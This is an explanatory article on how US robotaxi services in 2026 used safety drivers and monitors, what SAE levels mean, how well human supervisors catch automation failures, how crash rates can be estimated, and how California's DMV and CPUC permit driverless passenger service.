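# Why public robotaxi services kept operating with safety monitors: permits, validation and what companies meant by driverless

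## Who counts as the driver in a supervised or driverless robotaxi

A robotaxi is a car for hire that its developer intends to be driven by software instead of a paid driver. Passengers can now book one by phone app in well over a dozen US cities, most often from Waymo (owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet) or the carmaker Tesla. Many robotaxi services opened to the public with a company employee in the car, and some still run that way. A safety driver sits at the wheel and can steer or brake at once. A safety monitor sits elsewhere in the car, usually in the front passenger seat, and can stop the car or call for help. The term "on-board staff" covers both roles.

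In early December 2026, Tesla offered two different kinds of ride under the Robotaxi name. In Austin, Texas, the car arrived with no employee in it and quite possibly no steering wheel, because more than half the cars Tesla had registered for the service in Texas were Cybercabs, two-seaters without manual controls. In San Francisco, the car arrived with a Tesla employee in the driver's seat. Tesla promises a "driverless experience" on its *Robotaxi* web page, which fits the Austin ride. For the San Francisco ride, Tesla tells riders in its separate *FSD (Supervised) Rideshare Terms of Service*, named after its Full Self-Driving software, that the car operates at "SAE Level 2", that this does not make it autonomous, and that the driver must supervise actively and be ready to take over.

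So the San Francisco car has a driver in the ordinary sense, while nobody aboard the Austin car could be its driver. The cases in between are harder to classify, and engineers have terms for them.

### The driving task and the levels

The vocabulary comes from J3016, a standard first published in 2014 by SAE International, an association of automotive and aerospace engineers. SAE calls the moment-to-moment work of driving the dynamic driving task, whether a person or a machine does it. The task includes steering, controlling speed, watching for and responding to other road users and obstacles, planning manoeuvres such as lane changes, and signalling. It excludes choosing where and when to go, so a passenger who types in an address is not driving. A passenger who asks the car to pull over, as Tesla lets its Robotaxi riders do, is not driving either, because the software still has to make the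 stop.

Most arguments about levels turn on who watches the road and who copes when the automation fails.

At Level 2, the software both steers and controls speed, sometimes for long stretches, while a human watches the road the whole time and corrects its mistakes. That human is still the driver, even with feet off the pedals, and California law does not count such cars as autonomous vehicles. The driver is also responsible for deciding when to use the software. Tesla (2026) relied on this point in a February filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger carriers in the state, in response to Waymo's proposal that carriers obtain each rider's consent before any trip in a Level 2 car. Tesla replied that SAE leaves it to the driver to judge when engaging the system is appropriate, and that requiring the passenger's permission first would conflict with that.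 A rider can still ask at the start for the car to be driven by hand, and Tesla wrote that the driver should respect the request.

At Level 3, the software does all the driving within set conditions, including monitoring the road. The human may look away but has to take over when the system issues a request or when something on the car has plainly broken. This suits a private car owner in a motorway jam better than it suits a taxi fleet, which would still have to pay someone to sit behind the wheel.

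At Level 4, the software must also bring the car to a stable stop without anyone's help if a sensor fails or the car reaches the limits of the conditions it was designed for. SAE calls this stopped state the minimal risk condition.

Under SAE's definition, a car may reach a "minimal risk" condition by pulling on to the shoulder or by stopping in its lane, even if it blocks traffic. When a widespread power cut hit San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo cars stopped in traffic lanes and in the middle of intersections. Waymo had designed them to request confirmation from a human helper before crossing an intersection in a blackout, and there were more requests than the helpers could handle. Tesla, a competitor with an interest in the comparison, described this in its filing, partly from Waymo's own submission, and added that its own cars completed every ride that day without interruption.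 The difference is about what one would expect from the SAE levels, because the Tesla cars had human drivers, who could treat a dead traffic signal the way any driver does.

The set conditions at Levels 3 and 4 make up the operational design domain: the roads, areas, speeds, weather and hours in which the makers mean the system to drive itself. A Level 4 car need not be able to drive in snow if snow lies outside its domain. It does need to detect the snow and stop. (Level 5 would have no such limits, and no robotaxi company offers it.)

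The area shown on a robotaxi app's map may be smaller than the operational design domain for reasons unrelated to engineering. In August 2026 Nevada's transport regulator approved Tesla, Waymo and a third company, Aviari, to carry paying passengers in Clark County, which includes Las Vegas, and tied each approval to an operational design domain. The approved area includes the city's main airport, but no company may serve the airport until the county's aviation department agrees, according to *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (Nevada Department of Business & Industry, 2026).

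### Who decides the level

Developers declare the automation level of their own systems, and no laboratory determines it by testing. The level describes which driving tasks the software is meant to do and which a human is meant to do. A Level 4 system may therefore drive badly, while a system that goes thousands of miles between corrections is still Level 2 if its maker relies on a human to watch it.

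Putting a person in the car or taking one out does not change its SAE level either. In March 2026, Motional, the robotaxi company that Hyundai controls, put its Ioniq 5 cars on the Uber app in Las Vegas with a human behind the wheel (Modern Robotics & A.I., *Motional goes fully driverless on Uber in Las Vegas*, 2026). On 2 December it began sending the same cars out with nobody behind the wheel. Nam (2026), in *Hyundai Motor's Motional begins commercial service of robotaxi in Las Vegas*, describes them as Level 4. If Motional had designed them all along to operate without that person, they were already Level 4 in March under SAE's scheme, and what changed in December was Motional's willingness to rely on the design.

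Tesla's first Austin cars are harder to classify. From June 2025 they ran with an empty driver's seat and a safety monitor in the seat beside it. Electrek, in *Tesla’s Robotaxis are officially powered by human drivers* (2025), argued that this was basically the supervised software Tesla sells to ordinary owners, with the supervisor moved one seat over, and therefore not Level 4. Tesla, however, told users in a late July 2025 notice that California rides had a safety driver and that rides elsewhere were "conducted autonomously". Reuters covered the notice in *Tesla updates robotaxi users about chauffeur-style service in California, Business Insider reports* (2025).

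The disagreement is about what the monitor was for, which nobody could tell by looking into the car. If Tesla was counting on the monitor to catch the software's mistakes, then a human was doing part of the driving task by watching, and Electrek was right. If Tesla had instead designed the software to do everything and kept the monitor as a precaution while it gathered experience, then the cars were running a Level 4 system on trial, much like Motional's in March.

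Electrek was therefore too quick to conclude from the monitor's presence that the service was not Level 4, though its suspicion was fair. A monitor without a steering wheel doesn't fit well into any of the human roles in J3016, since the humans at Levels 2 and 3 must be able to take over the driving. An empty driver's seat doesn't show that a car has a sound Level 4 system either, because the seat would also be empty if somebody were supervising a weak system over a video link, or if the company had decided to take a risk.

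### Where the responsible human can be

A driverless ride is one with nobody from the company in the vehicle, although companies and statutes do not all use the word that way. A person outside the vehicle may still be involved, and safety depends on how much that person can do and how fast.

| Where the person is | What the person can do from there | A service that used it |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's seat | Steer, brake and accelerate at once with the ordinary controls | Tesla, San Francisco Bay Area, since July 2025 |
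| Front passenger seat | Watch the road and stop the car or call for help, but not drive it normally | Tesla, Austin, from June 2025 |
| Follow car | Watch from behind and reach the car soon after it stops; any command to the car has to travel over a radio link | Tesla, Austin, some early driverless rides in 2026 |
| Remote desk | Advise the car, or in some systems steer or brake it, subject to network delay and to how many cars need attention | Tesla, Austin, whose remote operators support the service |
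| Nowhere in real time | Nothing during normal driving; staff respond when the car sends a request or has already stopped | Waymo, between requests for remote assistance |

Within weeks of launch, Tesla's service showed the difference between the top two rows. InsideEVs reported in *Tesla Robotaxi Expands To San Francisco* that the Austin cars had a monitor in the passenger seat, while the San Francisco cars had a driver behind the wheel.

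Remote staff can do two kinds of work. In remote assistance, a person responds to a query from the car or suggests a way around an obstacle, while the car continues to drive itself. In remote driving, a person steers or brakes from afar and is therefore the driver in SAE's sense. Waymo's blackout procedure was remote assistance, because the helper confirmed that it was safe to cross and the software drove the car across. Tesla's arrangement is harder to classify. Tesla told the California commission that it had remote operators in Austin, with more in the Bay Area as a backup for the Austin service, and that basing them in the United States improved reliability for "safety-critical interventions". That sounds like more than advice, but Tesla did not specify in the filing what an operator can do to a moving car. Tesla calls rides without an employee aboard "unsupervised", but the term leaves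 open whether anyone is watching remotely.

The bottom row still involves humans. Waymo's cars depend on people in situations where the cars send a request, and the San Francisco power cut showed roughly how much. Between requests, no Waymo employee is responsible for catching the car's next mistake, whereas a safety driver has that job for the whole trip.

### American services in early December 2026

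| Service | Where | Employee in the car? | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 15 major US cities, by its parent company's October count | No | More than 500,000 paid rides a week |
| Tesla | Austin, Dallas, Fort Worth, Houston, San Antonio | No | Service areas from 144 to 690 square miles |
| Tesla | Miami, Orlando, Tampa | No | Service areas from 24 to 59 square miles |
| Tesla | San Francisco Bay Area | Yes, a safety driver in every car | Service area of 1,096 square miles |
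| Zoox | Las Vegas, San Francisco | No | Paid rides in Las Vegas since August 2026 |
| Motional, with Uber | Las Vegas | No, since 2 December | A handful of cars |
| Avride, with Uber | Dallas | Yes, a safety driver | Nine square miles of downtown at its launch in December 2025 |

Tesla's largest service area is the one where every car has a driver. Its Texas fleet has grown quickly, to 1,958 registered vehicles by 4 December, but registration only authorises a car to operate, so the figure doesn't show how many carry passengers on a given day. It also took a while to become clear that the Austin cars had no staff on board. Fourteen months after the launch there, Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, could still report only that this appeared to be the case.

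Waymo has permission to operate in much more territory than it serves. Maxwell (2026), in *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*, reported in August that California's two regulators had cleared it to operate in the rest of the Bay Area, Sacramento, and Southern California from Los Angeles to the Mexican border. Waymo said it would expand into these areas gradually. It calls rides with no employee aboard "rider-only".

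Zoox, which Amazon owns, builds a vehicle with no driver's seat. *Amazon-Owned Zoox Expands Robotaxi Service Across San Francisco* (Maxwell, 2026), published on 7 December, describes the company's expansion from mostly downtown San Francisco to eight more neighbourhoods, including the Sunset and the Richmond.

Motional's driverless service was only days old. Dnistran's *Hyundai's Robotaxi Service Is Now Fully Driverless* reported that it started with a handful of cars, which pick up passengers at casinos on the Strip and at venues downtown, with more to follow by the end of the year. Motional had been carrying Uber passengers in Las Vegas on and off since 2022. TechSpot's *Robotaxi race heats up in Las Vegas as Hyundai and Uber enter* (2026) called the employees in those earlier cars "safety monitors", but they could take control at any moment, as a safety driver does. News reports often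 mix the two terms, so it helps to check where the person sat.

A robotaxi passenger in Dallas may get an Avride car through Uber with a safety driver at the wheel, or a Tesla with nobody from the company inside.

Another Uber partnership is close to opening to the public. Uber and Nuro, which makes the driving software, have begun running Lucid Gravity cars around the Bay Area with the driver's seat empty, as Maxwell (2026) reported in *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests In Bay Area* on 24 November. The partners' employees will ride first, and GeekRadar's *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver’s seat empty* (2026) reports that the companies expect to admit the public in the first quarter of 2027. If that plan holds, the service will have no employee aboard from its first public ride. Zoox's service also opened that way, while Waymo's, Tesla's and Motional's opened with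 an employee in the car.

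## What a safety monitor does and how well it works

For an employee in the car to prevent a crash, four things have to happen within a few seconds. First, the employee has to notice a hazard or an odd movement of the car, usually without an alarm, because software that has misread a scene will rarely flag its own error. Second, the employee has to judge whether the car is going to deal with it. Unlike ordinary drivers, who know what they are about to do, the employee has to infer the car's next action from how it moves. Third, the employee has to turn the wheel, brake or press a button. Fourth, the car has to respond. At 44 mph, it travels about 65 feet for every second that the first three steps take.

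A monitor judging whether to intervene can wait to see if the car brakes, but will sometimes wait too long. Intervening without ever waiting would mean repeatedly interrupting a car that was about to brake anyway.

### A steering wheel or a stop button

A safety driver can brake gently or hard, steer round an obstacle, accelerate out of a junction, or drive the rest of the way. Tesla's first monitors in Austin could do little of this. Electrek (2025) described them as sitting in the front passenger seat with their fingers on a kill switch, and according to Jalopnik's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxi Rollout Is About Looking Good And Little Else*, they could only shut the car down from there. According to Tesla's crash reports, they could also ask a remote operator for help when the car got stuck.

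A stop button works well for an obstacle straight ahead at low speed, but it is much less useful when the car is already in the wrong place. Fortune (2025) reported that in launch week a passenger filmed a Tesla, with a monitor aboard, hesitating at an intersection and then entering a lane meant for oncoming traffic. Stopping there would have left the car facing the traffic. The investment firm ARK Invest filmed another ride in which the car could not complete a left turn into a parking lot. The monitor got out in the middle of the road, climbed into the driver's seat and made the turn manually.

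Electrek argued that Tesla had left the driver's seat empty purely for appearances, and that this made the service less safe. The motive is a guess, but the safety point is hard to dispute, because a person behind the wheel can stop the car, as a monitor in the passenger seat can, and also has all the other controls. How much safety Tesla gave up is less clear. Electrek later conceded that having the monitor in the passenger seat had not added much risk while the cars kept to slower surface streets.

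When Tesla extended the Austin service to highways on 1 September 2025, it put the monitor in the driver's seat, which made that person a safety driver. This conflicts with Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan*, in which the company told emergency crews that nobody would be in that seat while the car was in autonomous mode.

### How well people watch a system that rarely fails

Psychologists have studied this kind of work since the 1940s, when Mackworth examined radar operators watching a screen for rare signals. *Underload on the Road*, a study of partially automated driving, summarizes later research showing that people get worse at spotting rare events mainly during the first 15 minutes, and that their performance levels off over the next 30 to 90 minutes. Undemanding tasks make the decline more likely. A robotaxi safety monitor works far longer than 15 minutes at a time,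 so most of a shift comes after the drop.

A related problem is complacency, which researchers define as checking an automated system too rarely and missing failures as a result. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still did worse than people doing the task by hand. Both experts and novices become complacent. As robotaxi software improves, safety monitors see fewer failures and become more likely to miss the next failure.

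People supervising an automated car can crash even while watching the road. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) reports three test-track experiments in which 106 drivers supervised a highly reliable automated car. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead swung out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some drivers had received explicit instructions about the system's limits, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object. They had seen it but expected the car to deal with it, so they failed at the judging step. All the drivers who crashed had high trust in the automation.

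In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, even the drivers who reacted made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later under automation than when driving themselves, and with less time left before a collision.

Exact takeover times are less reliable. In *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put the minimum at 4.12 seconds when the driver has to brake and 1.87 seconds when the driver has to steer. They ran each scenario three times, using two Level 2 cars and two experienced drivers whom they had briefed. They told the drivers to act once a collision was two seconds away if the car had given no warning and had not responded to the obstacle, so the times partly reflect the rules of the test. A more useful result is that neither car ever prompted its driver to take over,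 although the researchers had modelled the scenarios on real crashes.

Most of these experiments used ordinary drivers, and a trained employee whose job depends on paying attention might do better. The best-documented case of a trained employee failing is the crash that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona.

### The Tempe crash of 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving software struck a woman pushing a bicycle across a road. A safety driver was at the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and a camera facing the driver.

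| Seconds before impact | The software | The safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Had not yet detected the pedestrian | Looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detected the pedestrian and classified her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Predicted that the "vehicle" would stay in the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Determined that a collision was imminent and held back from braking for one second | Looking down, then up at about 1 second |
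| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Still in control until she took the wheel | Began to steer |

The car was doing 39 mph when it hit her.

Uber's software kept changing its classification of the pedestrian and discarded the record of her earlier movements each time, so it never detected that she was crossing. Uber had built in the one-second pause to avoid braking for false alarms, and counted on the safety driver to take over. It had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its software was driving, partly because the radars might interfere with each other. This left the safety driver as the last protection against a crash. In Volvo's simulations, the disabled braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

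An attentive driver would probably have prevented the crash. The car needed about 2.1 seconds to stop from 44 mph, and the NTSB concluded that such a driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see the pedestrian and start to respond. This driver was streaming a television show. She looked down for 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car had been moving on public roads, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. On an earlier pass along the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight without incident.

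The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had contributed through poor risk assessment, poor supervision of its drivers and a lack of measures against complacency. The company had cameras pointing at its drivers, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one, leaving one person to watch the road and log events on a tablet. The NTSB treated her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency and wrote that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures.

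When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and installed a camera system that alerted the driver and a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. The system would very likely have caught the Tempe driver looking away on her first loop. It would do less to help drivers like those who crashed on a test track while looking at the obstacle.

For this reason, a company cannot assume that the monitor will catch every failure when it argues that its road tests are safe. Developers use a safety case, a structured argument, to show that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (2023), a safety case for road testing has to cover both the failures the developer expects and how effective human supervisors actually are against them.

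### What a monitored fleet's crash count leaves out

The same uncertainty affects anyone trying to judge the software from the fleet's crashes. Suppose that the software, left to itself, would make a certain number of dangerous failures per million miles, meaning failures that end in a crash unless somebody steps in. Suppose also that the person aboard catches a share c of them. Then

observed crash rate = (1 − c) × failure rate

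and the unaided rate is the observed rate divided by (1 − c). If the person catches half the failures, the software alone would crash twice as often as the record suggests. With c = 0.9 it would crash ten times as often, and with c = 0.99 a hundred times. A company that knows only that its monitors are "very good" could be wrong about its software by a factor of ten.

Waymo once published enough data to work out c for a real fleet. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles that the company's cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with a trained operator at the wheel. The cars had 19 actual contacts with other road users, and according to Waymo's simulations, the operators prevented 27 more. That makes c 27 out of 46, or about 0.59. Without the operators, the cars would have had about 2.4 times as many contacts.

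The proportion of simulated contacts varied widely by type of crash. Of 16 rear-end contacts, 14 actually happened, all of them when another driver ran into the Waymo, which an operator can do little to prevent. Of 15 collisions between crossing or turning vehicles, which tend to be more severe, Waymo classed 14 as simulated outcomes. Across all types, 13 of the 17 contacts that Waymo thought could cause injury were simulated, compared with 16 of the 30 for which it expected none. The operators' interventions therefore made the software look safer than it was, in both the number and the severity of crashes.

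Counting every takeover as a prevented crash would overstate the safety monitor's effect. Schwall and colleagues found in simulations that more than 99.9% of disengagements (moments when the automated mode switched off for any reason) would not have led to contact. The simulations produced 27 contacts, which implies more than 27,000 disengagements. Most disengagements were unrelated to safety, and in others a cautious operator stepped in when the car would have coped.

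Waymo replayed takeovers in simulation to tell which ones mattered. Engineers started the simulated car with the position and speed it had just before the takeover, fed it the recorded sensor data and let the same version of the software keep driving. If the simulated car's path overlapped with that of another road user, they also had to simulate that person's reaction. For example, the software might begin to slow for a pedestrian who isn't going to cross, and the operator might take over and speed up again. If the replay kept the car behind on its recorded path, that car would hit the slowing Waymo, even though a real driver would have braked.

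The result depends on a model of how people brake and swerve. Waymo used its own proprietary model, which gave a single response to each situation. Schwall and colleagues called such simulations "informative, but not definitive". The c of 0.59 is therefore an estimate by a company with a stake in the result, though it is much better than no estimate.

The formula also leaves out the chance that the monitor will cause a crash. Before the Tempe crash, an Uber safety driver took control to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car.

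### The crashes of Tesla's monitored Austin fleet

Companies running automated cars in the United States must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. For most of a year, Tesla was the only operator to black out the crash description in every report it filed. It argued that it would "suffer financial harm" if competitors could read the descriptions.

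The number of crashes was public even while Tesla's reports were redacted. Bloomberg News' *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Drivers Start in Austin* (2026) said Tesla had reported nine crashes in six months of 2025, and DSHR's Blog (2026) noted that the total had reached 14 by February 2026. In May 2026, Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* reported that Tesla had refiled all the reports without redactions. The 17 reports covered July 2025 to March 2026, and every crash happened with a monitor aboard. Alvarez's *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (2026) reproduced the descriptions and sorted them by who or what made the contact.

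| Who or what made the contact | Crashes | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Another road user | 8 | Four vehicles ran into the back of a Tesla; a scooter, a bus, a pedicab and a reversing car made the other contacts |
| The car under Tesla's software | 7 | Contacts with a metal chain, a trailer hitch, a wooden pole, a parked tow truck, two kerbs and a dog |
| The car under a remote driver | 2 | A fence at 8 mph and a construction barricade at 9 mph |

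These accounts come from Tesla, and they changed how the crashes were understood. In February, Fortune (2026) had called one crash "perhaps most damning" in which a car driving straight hit a fixed object at 17 mph. Tesla said that uneven pavement had punctured a tyre and that the wheel touched a kerb as the car pulled over. The worst injury was to a monitor, who sought medical evaluation after an SUV ran into the back of a Tesla creeping forward at 2 mph. Electrek, which had criticised the redactions for months, accepted that most of the crashes were not the software's fault.

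The two remote-driving crashes happened after the car had stopped and the monitor had asked for help, and neither monitor prevented the crash. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that the monitor was behind the wheel in both, although Tesla's Austin monitors normally sat on the passenger side in July 2025, when the first crash happened.

In most of the software's seven contacts, it misjudged a clearance at low speed. None was a serious failure that the monitor failed to stop. Either the software rarely failed seriously, or the monitors caught it when it did. Crash reports can't show which, because they leave out the crashes that someone prevented. Without a count of those near misses and a replay of each, like Waymo's, nobody outside Tesla can work out c for this fleet.

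Critics have compared Tesla's robotaxi fleet with human drivers. In February, Fortune (2026) reported Electrek's estimate that the fleet had 14 crashes in roughly 800,000 paid miles, or one every 57,000 miles, nearly four times the rate Tesla gives for human drivers. The mileage is uncertain. In January, Electrek's *Tesla starts Robotaxi rides without safety monitor in Austin* had put the fleet at eight crashes in 250,000 miles through early November and called that one crash every 60,000 miles, but those figures give one about every 31,000 miles.

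Some comparisons put Tesla's crash rate at nine times the human rate. The objection to them is that the two rates count different things. Robotaxi companies report kerb scrapes and clipped mirrors to NHTSA, while the usual human figure of one crash per 500,000 miles covers only crashes that the police recorded. Adding an estimate of unreported crashes raises the human rate to about one per 200,000 miles. With Tesla's rate at one per 55,000 miles, the ratio then drops from 9 to 3.6. *More On Robotaxis* on DSHR's Blog (2026) argues that the true ratio lies in between, because three of the nine crashes behind that Tesla rate were probably too minor for a human driver to report. Without those three, Tesla's rate is about six times the police-reported human rate.

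The objection is sound and invalidates the ninefold figure, but Tesla's crash rate is still higher than that of human drivers. It would also be unfair to remove crashes caused by other drivers from Tesla's total alone, since the human totals include such crashes too.

A comparison with Waymo avoids the reporting problem, because both companies report to NHTSA under the same order. Electrek's January article put Waymo's rate at about one crash per 98,600 miles. By that figure, the monitored Teslas crashed about 1.7 times as often as Waymo's cars with nobody aboard. The two fleets drove in different places, and Tesla's rate is based on only 14 crashes, so the gap could easily be wider or narrower. Tesla's rate also excludes any crashes its monitors prevented.

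Tesla has responded indirectly to critics of its crash record. On an earnings call in the summer of 2026, its head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, said that the cars had driven 380,000 miles without monitors and with "zero notable incidents". The critics had counted crashes with monitors aboard, so his figures cover different driving. Tesla also decides which incidents count as notable.

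## How California permits rides without a driver

In California, a company needs permission from two state agencies before it can sell a ride in a car with nobody at the wheel. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether an automated car may use public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the company may carry passengers and whether it may charge them. Each agency issues its permits in a set order, and the CPUC will not authorise a kind of service until the DMV has issued the matching permit. Both agencies call a car with a safety driver "drivered".

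### The DMV's three permits

A company starts with a permit to test with a safety driver. Before its cars go on public roads, it must test them under controlled conditions that resemble those roads, and it needs $5 million in insurance or an equivalent. The application fee is $3,600 for ten cars and 20 drivers. The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires safety drivers to sit in the driver's seat, ready to take over immediately. The company certifies that each driver has had no drink-driving conviction in the past ten years and has finished its training course, which must include practice in recovering from hazardous situations. With this permit, a company can test on any public road in the state. The California DMV (2026) listed 26 permit holders on 23 October.

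The next permit is for driverless testing. The DMV uses "driverless" to mean that nobody is in the driver's seat, so an employee may still ride elsewhere in the car. Tesla's 2025 arrangement in Austin, with an empty driver's seat and a safety monitor beside it, would have needed this permit in California. Applicants certify that their system is Level 4 or 5 and can operate without a driver. They must also tell local authorities in writing which roads they will use, at what hours and with how many cars, but they don't need the authorities' consent.

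As of 5 November, six companies were allowed to test without a driver. The DMV limits their testing to specified places, hours, weather and speeds. Nuro, whose software drives the Lucid cars that Uber plans to offer, may test without a driver in Santa Clara and San Mateo counties at up to 45 mph, including in light rain and light to moderate fog.

The last permit is for deployment, which the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* defines as operation on public roads outside a testing programme. The DMV grants it once satisfied that the cars do not pose an unreasonable risk. Waymo, Zoox, Nuro and Mercedes-Benz had deployment permits in November, although the Mercedes permit is for daytime freeway driving at up to 40 mph, not for taxis. A company may not charge the public for a ride in a test vehicle, so it needs a deployment permit before it can earn fares from an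 autonomous car.

### The rules of April 2026

The DMV replaced its testing and deployment rules on 28 April 2026 (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Before a company can apply to deploy light vehicles, it must now test them for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and then another 50,000 miles without one (Mishra, Reuters, 2026). Heavy trucks must complete 500,000 miles at each stage.

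Only miles that the software drives count towards the first 50,000, and the company must drive them on public roads throughout the operational design domain it wants to use. Some later changes to a driverless testing permit require at least 25,000 miles with a safety driver. When it applies, the company reports the past year's crashes, certain braking events and every failure that kept the software from driving reliably, with the causes.

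The requirement sets a minimum distance but no maximum failure rate. Human drivers cover about ten times that distance between police-recorded crashes, so completing it provides little evidence about whether a car is safer than they are. The DMV has to judge that mainly from the safety case.

Every applicant must describe its safety case, even for testing with a safety driver. The description must cover what happens when components fail or when every component works but the software misjudges a scene. It must also cover how the company handles cybersecurity, maintains its cars and investigates crashes. An applicant for driverless testing must also give the average and maximum delay on the link between the car and its remote staff, and explain how it tested that the cars can cope with the delay.

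The DMV may consult outside experts when it reviews a safety case, but it doesn't have to. The company files a "comprehensive description" of its argument and evidence, so an official who wants to see the underlying test results may have to ask for them. The DMV can demand more information, and it must refuse an application that is still deficient after the company has had a reasonable chance to fix it.

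Some of the new provisions took effect immediately, and the DMV is phasing in others, according to Automotive Fleet. Since 1 July 2026, a company applying to test light vehicles without a driver has had to certify that emergency services can reach its remote staff within 30 seconds. It must also be able to order its fleet out of an area within two minutes of an official's message. Popa (2026) reported in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* that the Teamsters union sued in August to have the rules repealed, so they may not last in their present form.

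### The CPUC's permits and the first fare

The DMV's new rules did not change the CPUC's separate requirements for robotaxis, as Inside Global Tech pointed out. The basic requirement is a charter-party carrier permit, known as a TCP, which limousine firms also hold. The charter-party law covers anyone who transports people by motor vehicle for payment, unless an exclusion applies, and permit holders must renew every three years.

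A company needs both a charter-party permit and a place in one of four programmes to carry passengers in autonomous cars, according to the CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*. The CPUC created the two pilot programmes in 2018 and the two deployment programmes in 2020.

| CPUC authority | DMV permit it depends on | Safety driver? | Fares? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivered pilot | Testing with a driver | Yes | No |
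| Driverless pilot | Driverless testing | No | No |
| Drivered deployment | Deployment | Yes | Yes |
| Driverless deployment | Deployment | No | Yes |
| Charter-party permit alone, with a Level 2 car | None | Yes, as the ordinary driver | Yes |

Companies in the pilots also cannot put strangers together in a shared ride, though those in the deployment programmes can, according to the chart in Inside Global Tech's *CPUC Issues Its First Autonomous Vehicle Drivered Deployment Permits* (2022).

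The last row of the table matters most for Tesla. An autonomous car with a safety driver and a Level 2 car with a driver can look identical to a passenger, with an employee at the wheel and software doing most of the driving. The operator of the Level 2 car can charge for rides from the first day, but the operator of the autonomous car has to carry people free until it has a deployment permit from the DMV. Under the 2026 rules, it cannot apply for that permit until it has tested without a driver, even if it only wants to charge for rides with a safety driver.

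Waymo went through the CPUC's programmes over several years. It and Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, first carried passengers free in the drivered pilot, according to the CPUC (2022). In February 2022 the CPUC let both companies charge for rides with a safety driver. Waymo joined the driverless pilot in November 2022, again carrying passengers free, and could charge for driverless rides from August 2023.

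Before a company can carry passengers without a driver, it must write a passenger safety plan. For driverless deployment, the plan must explain how riders will find the right car, get in and out safely, and reach a person during the trip. It must also explain what the company will do if someone threatens a rider, and how all this works for riders with disabilities. A company applies through a filing called an advice letter, and the commissioners vote on its first application for driverless deployment. If it later wants to change its service in a way that materially affects the safety plan, it sends another advice letter, which commission staff can approve.

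### Waymo's fourth advice letter

Waymo had filed four of these letters by 2026. The dates come from the CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).

| Letter | Filed | Approved | Days | Where Waymo could then charge for driverless rides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 December 2022 | 10 August 2023 | 241 | San Francisco and part of San Mateo County |
| 2 | 19 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 | 42 | Also parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula |
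| 3 | 26 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 | 54 | Also more of the Peninsula, including San José |
| 4 | 28 January 2026 | 14 August 2026 | 198 | Also further parts of Northern and Southern California |

With the fourth approval, Waymo's territory reached across 18 counties, from Sonoma in the north to San Diego, according to Electrek.

Because the DMV had already approved the larger area and a new vehicle, the Ojai, on 21 November 2025, Waymo asked CPUC staff only to approve an updated passenger safety plan covering both, which would also allow it to charge fares there. Additions to the plan included a way for riders to sound the horn to find their car, an on-screen button for urgent help, and a tool that lets support staff send a replacement car when a trip breaks down.

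Staff checked whether the plan covered everything on the commission's list. Staff reviewing this kind of letter decide only "as a technical matter" whether a request falls within what the commissioners have already authorised. They did not assess how well the cars drive, because that is the DMV's job.

This leaves little room for objections. San Diego's Metropolitan Transit System, which runs the buses and trolleys, warned that stalled Waymos could block its tracks, citing the San Francisco power cut of December 2025. It also wanted local governments to have a say in whether robotaxis operate on their streets. Its taxicab committee argued that Waymo would put drivers out of work. Staff ruled that neither had given a valid ground for protest. They referred questions about safe driving to the DMV and questions about competition and local control to the commission's general rulemaking. Twenty-nine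 organisations and individuals wrote in support, including Mothers Against Drunk Driving and the Golden Gate Restaurant Association.

Neither agency's review dealt with the concern about blocked tracks. The DMV had approved the expansion a month before the power cut, and the CPUC staff who reviewed it afterwards had no authority over how the cars behave at a dark traffic signal. They could ask about passengers, and on 1 May they requested more information on how Waymo protects riders during major disruptions and keeps unaccompanied children out of its cars. Waymo answered on 15 May with a supplement describing its incident teams, messages to riders, age checks and in-car detection. Staff found the answer responsive and approved the letter on 14 August, six weeks before the end of the review period they had set.

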